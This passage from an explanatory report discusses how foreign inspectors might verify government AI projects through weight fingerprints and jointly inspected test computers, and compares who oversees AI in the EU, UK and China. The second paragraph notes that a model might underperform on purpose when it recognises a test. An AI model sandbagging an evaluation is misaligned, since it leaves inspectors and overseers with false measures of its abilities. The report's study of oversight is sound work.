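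A version for AI might begin with a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. The foreign institute would send its tests to the host's data centre, where a computer that both sides had inspected would run them and release only the agreed scores. Inspectors could later recheck the fingerprint to see whether the project was still using the same model. OpenMined's work with CAISI on analysing data without seeing it could help.

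This approach has three serious difficulties. Unlike plutonium, an AI model might disguise itself by underperforming if it recognised the test. The scores themselves could also be secret, since no government wants a rival to know exactly how good its hacking model is. And a fingerprint of one model would not show whether there is a second model in another building. Inspectors might therefore do better to start with simpler facts, such as how much computing power a known data centre is using.

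An international body could do this work only if governments gave it access. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear material in most countries, but it has no right to inspect the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers, and governments might insist on the same exception for military AI. Burnham wants the G20 countries, which include the United States and China, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He proposes that independent experts check how developers manage risk, but has so far described this as a duty for companies. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. MacAskill's plan, in which founding governments would hold kill switches, goes much further because its members would own the project together.

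### The six questions

| Question | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers, and who can remove them? | The Commission controls the AI Office. The Parliament and member states appoint the data protection supervisor. | Ministers control UK AISI. The MoD chooses most of its own reviewers. | The Party and state control the CAC. Institutions choose their own ethics committees. |
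| Who pays them? | The EU budget, which also helps fund the models. | The government, which gives UK AISI about eight times CAISI's budget. | The state pays the CAC. Developers pay for their own assessments. |
| What may they see? | The AI Office can demand information about models on the market, but the Act excludes military uses. | UK AISI sees what developers and departments agree to show it. | The CAC can examine public services. Access to military work is unknown. |
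| Do they have the expertise? | The AI Office has a technical safety unit. The data protection supervisor mainly knows privacy. | UK AISI does. The MoD knows weapons better than frontier models. | The CAC knows content control. State-backed laboratories study frontier risks. |
| Can they stop work? | The AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model on the market, but not a secret government project. | UK AISI cannot. The Defence Safety Authority can halt unsafe military activities. | The CAC can block a public service. Nobody outside China knows who could halt a military project. |
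| Who learns their findings? | The developer and the Commission, which publishes some decisions. | Ministers, developers and often the public. The MoD publishes little. | Mainly the developer and the authorities, though some laboratories publish their tests. |
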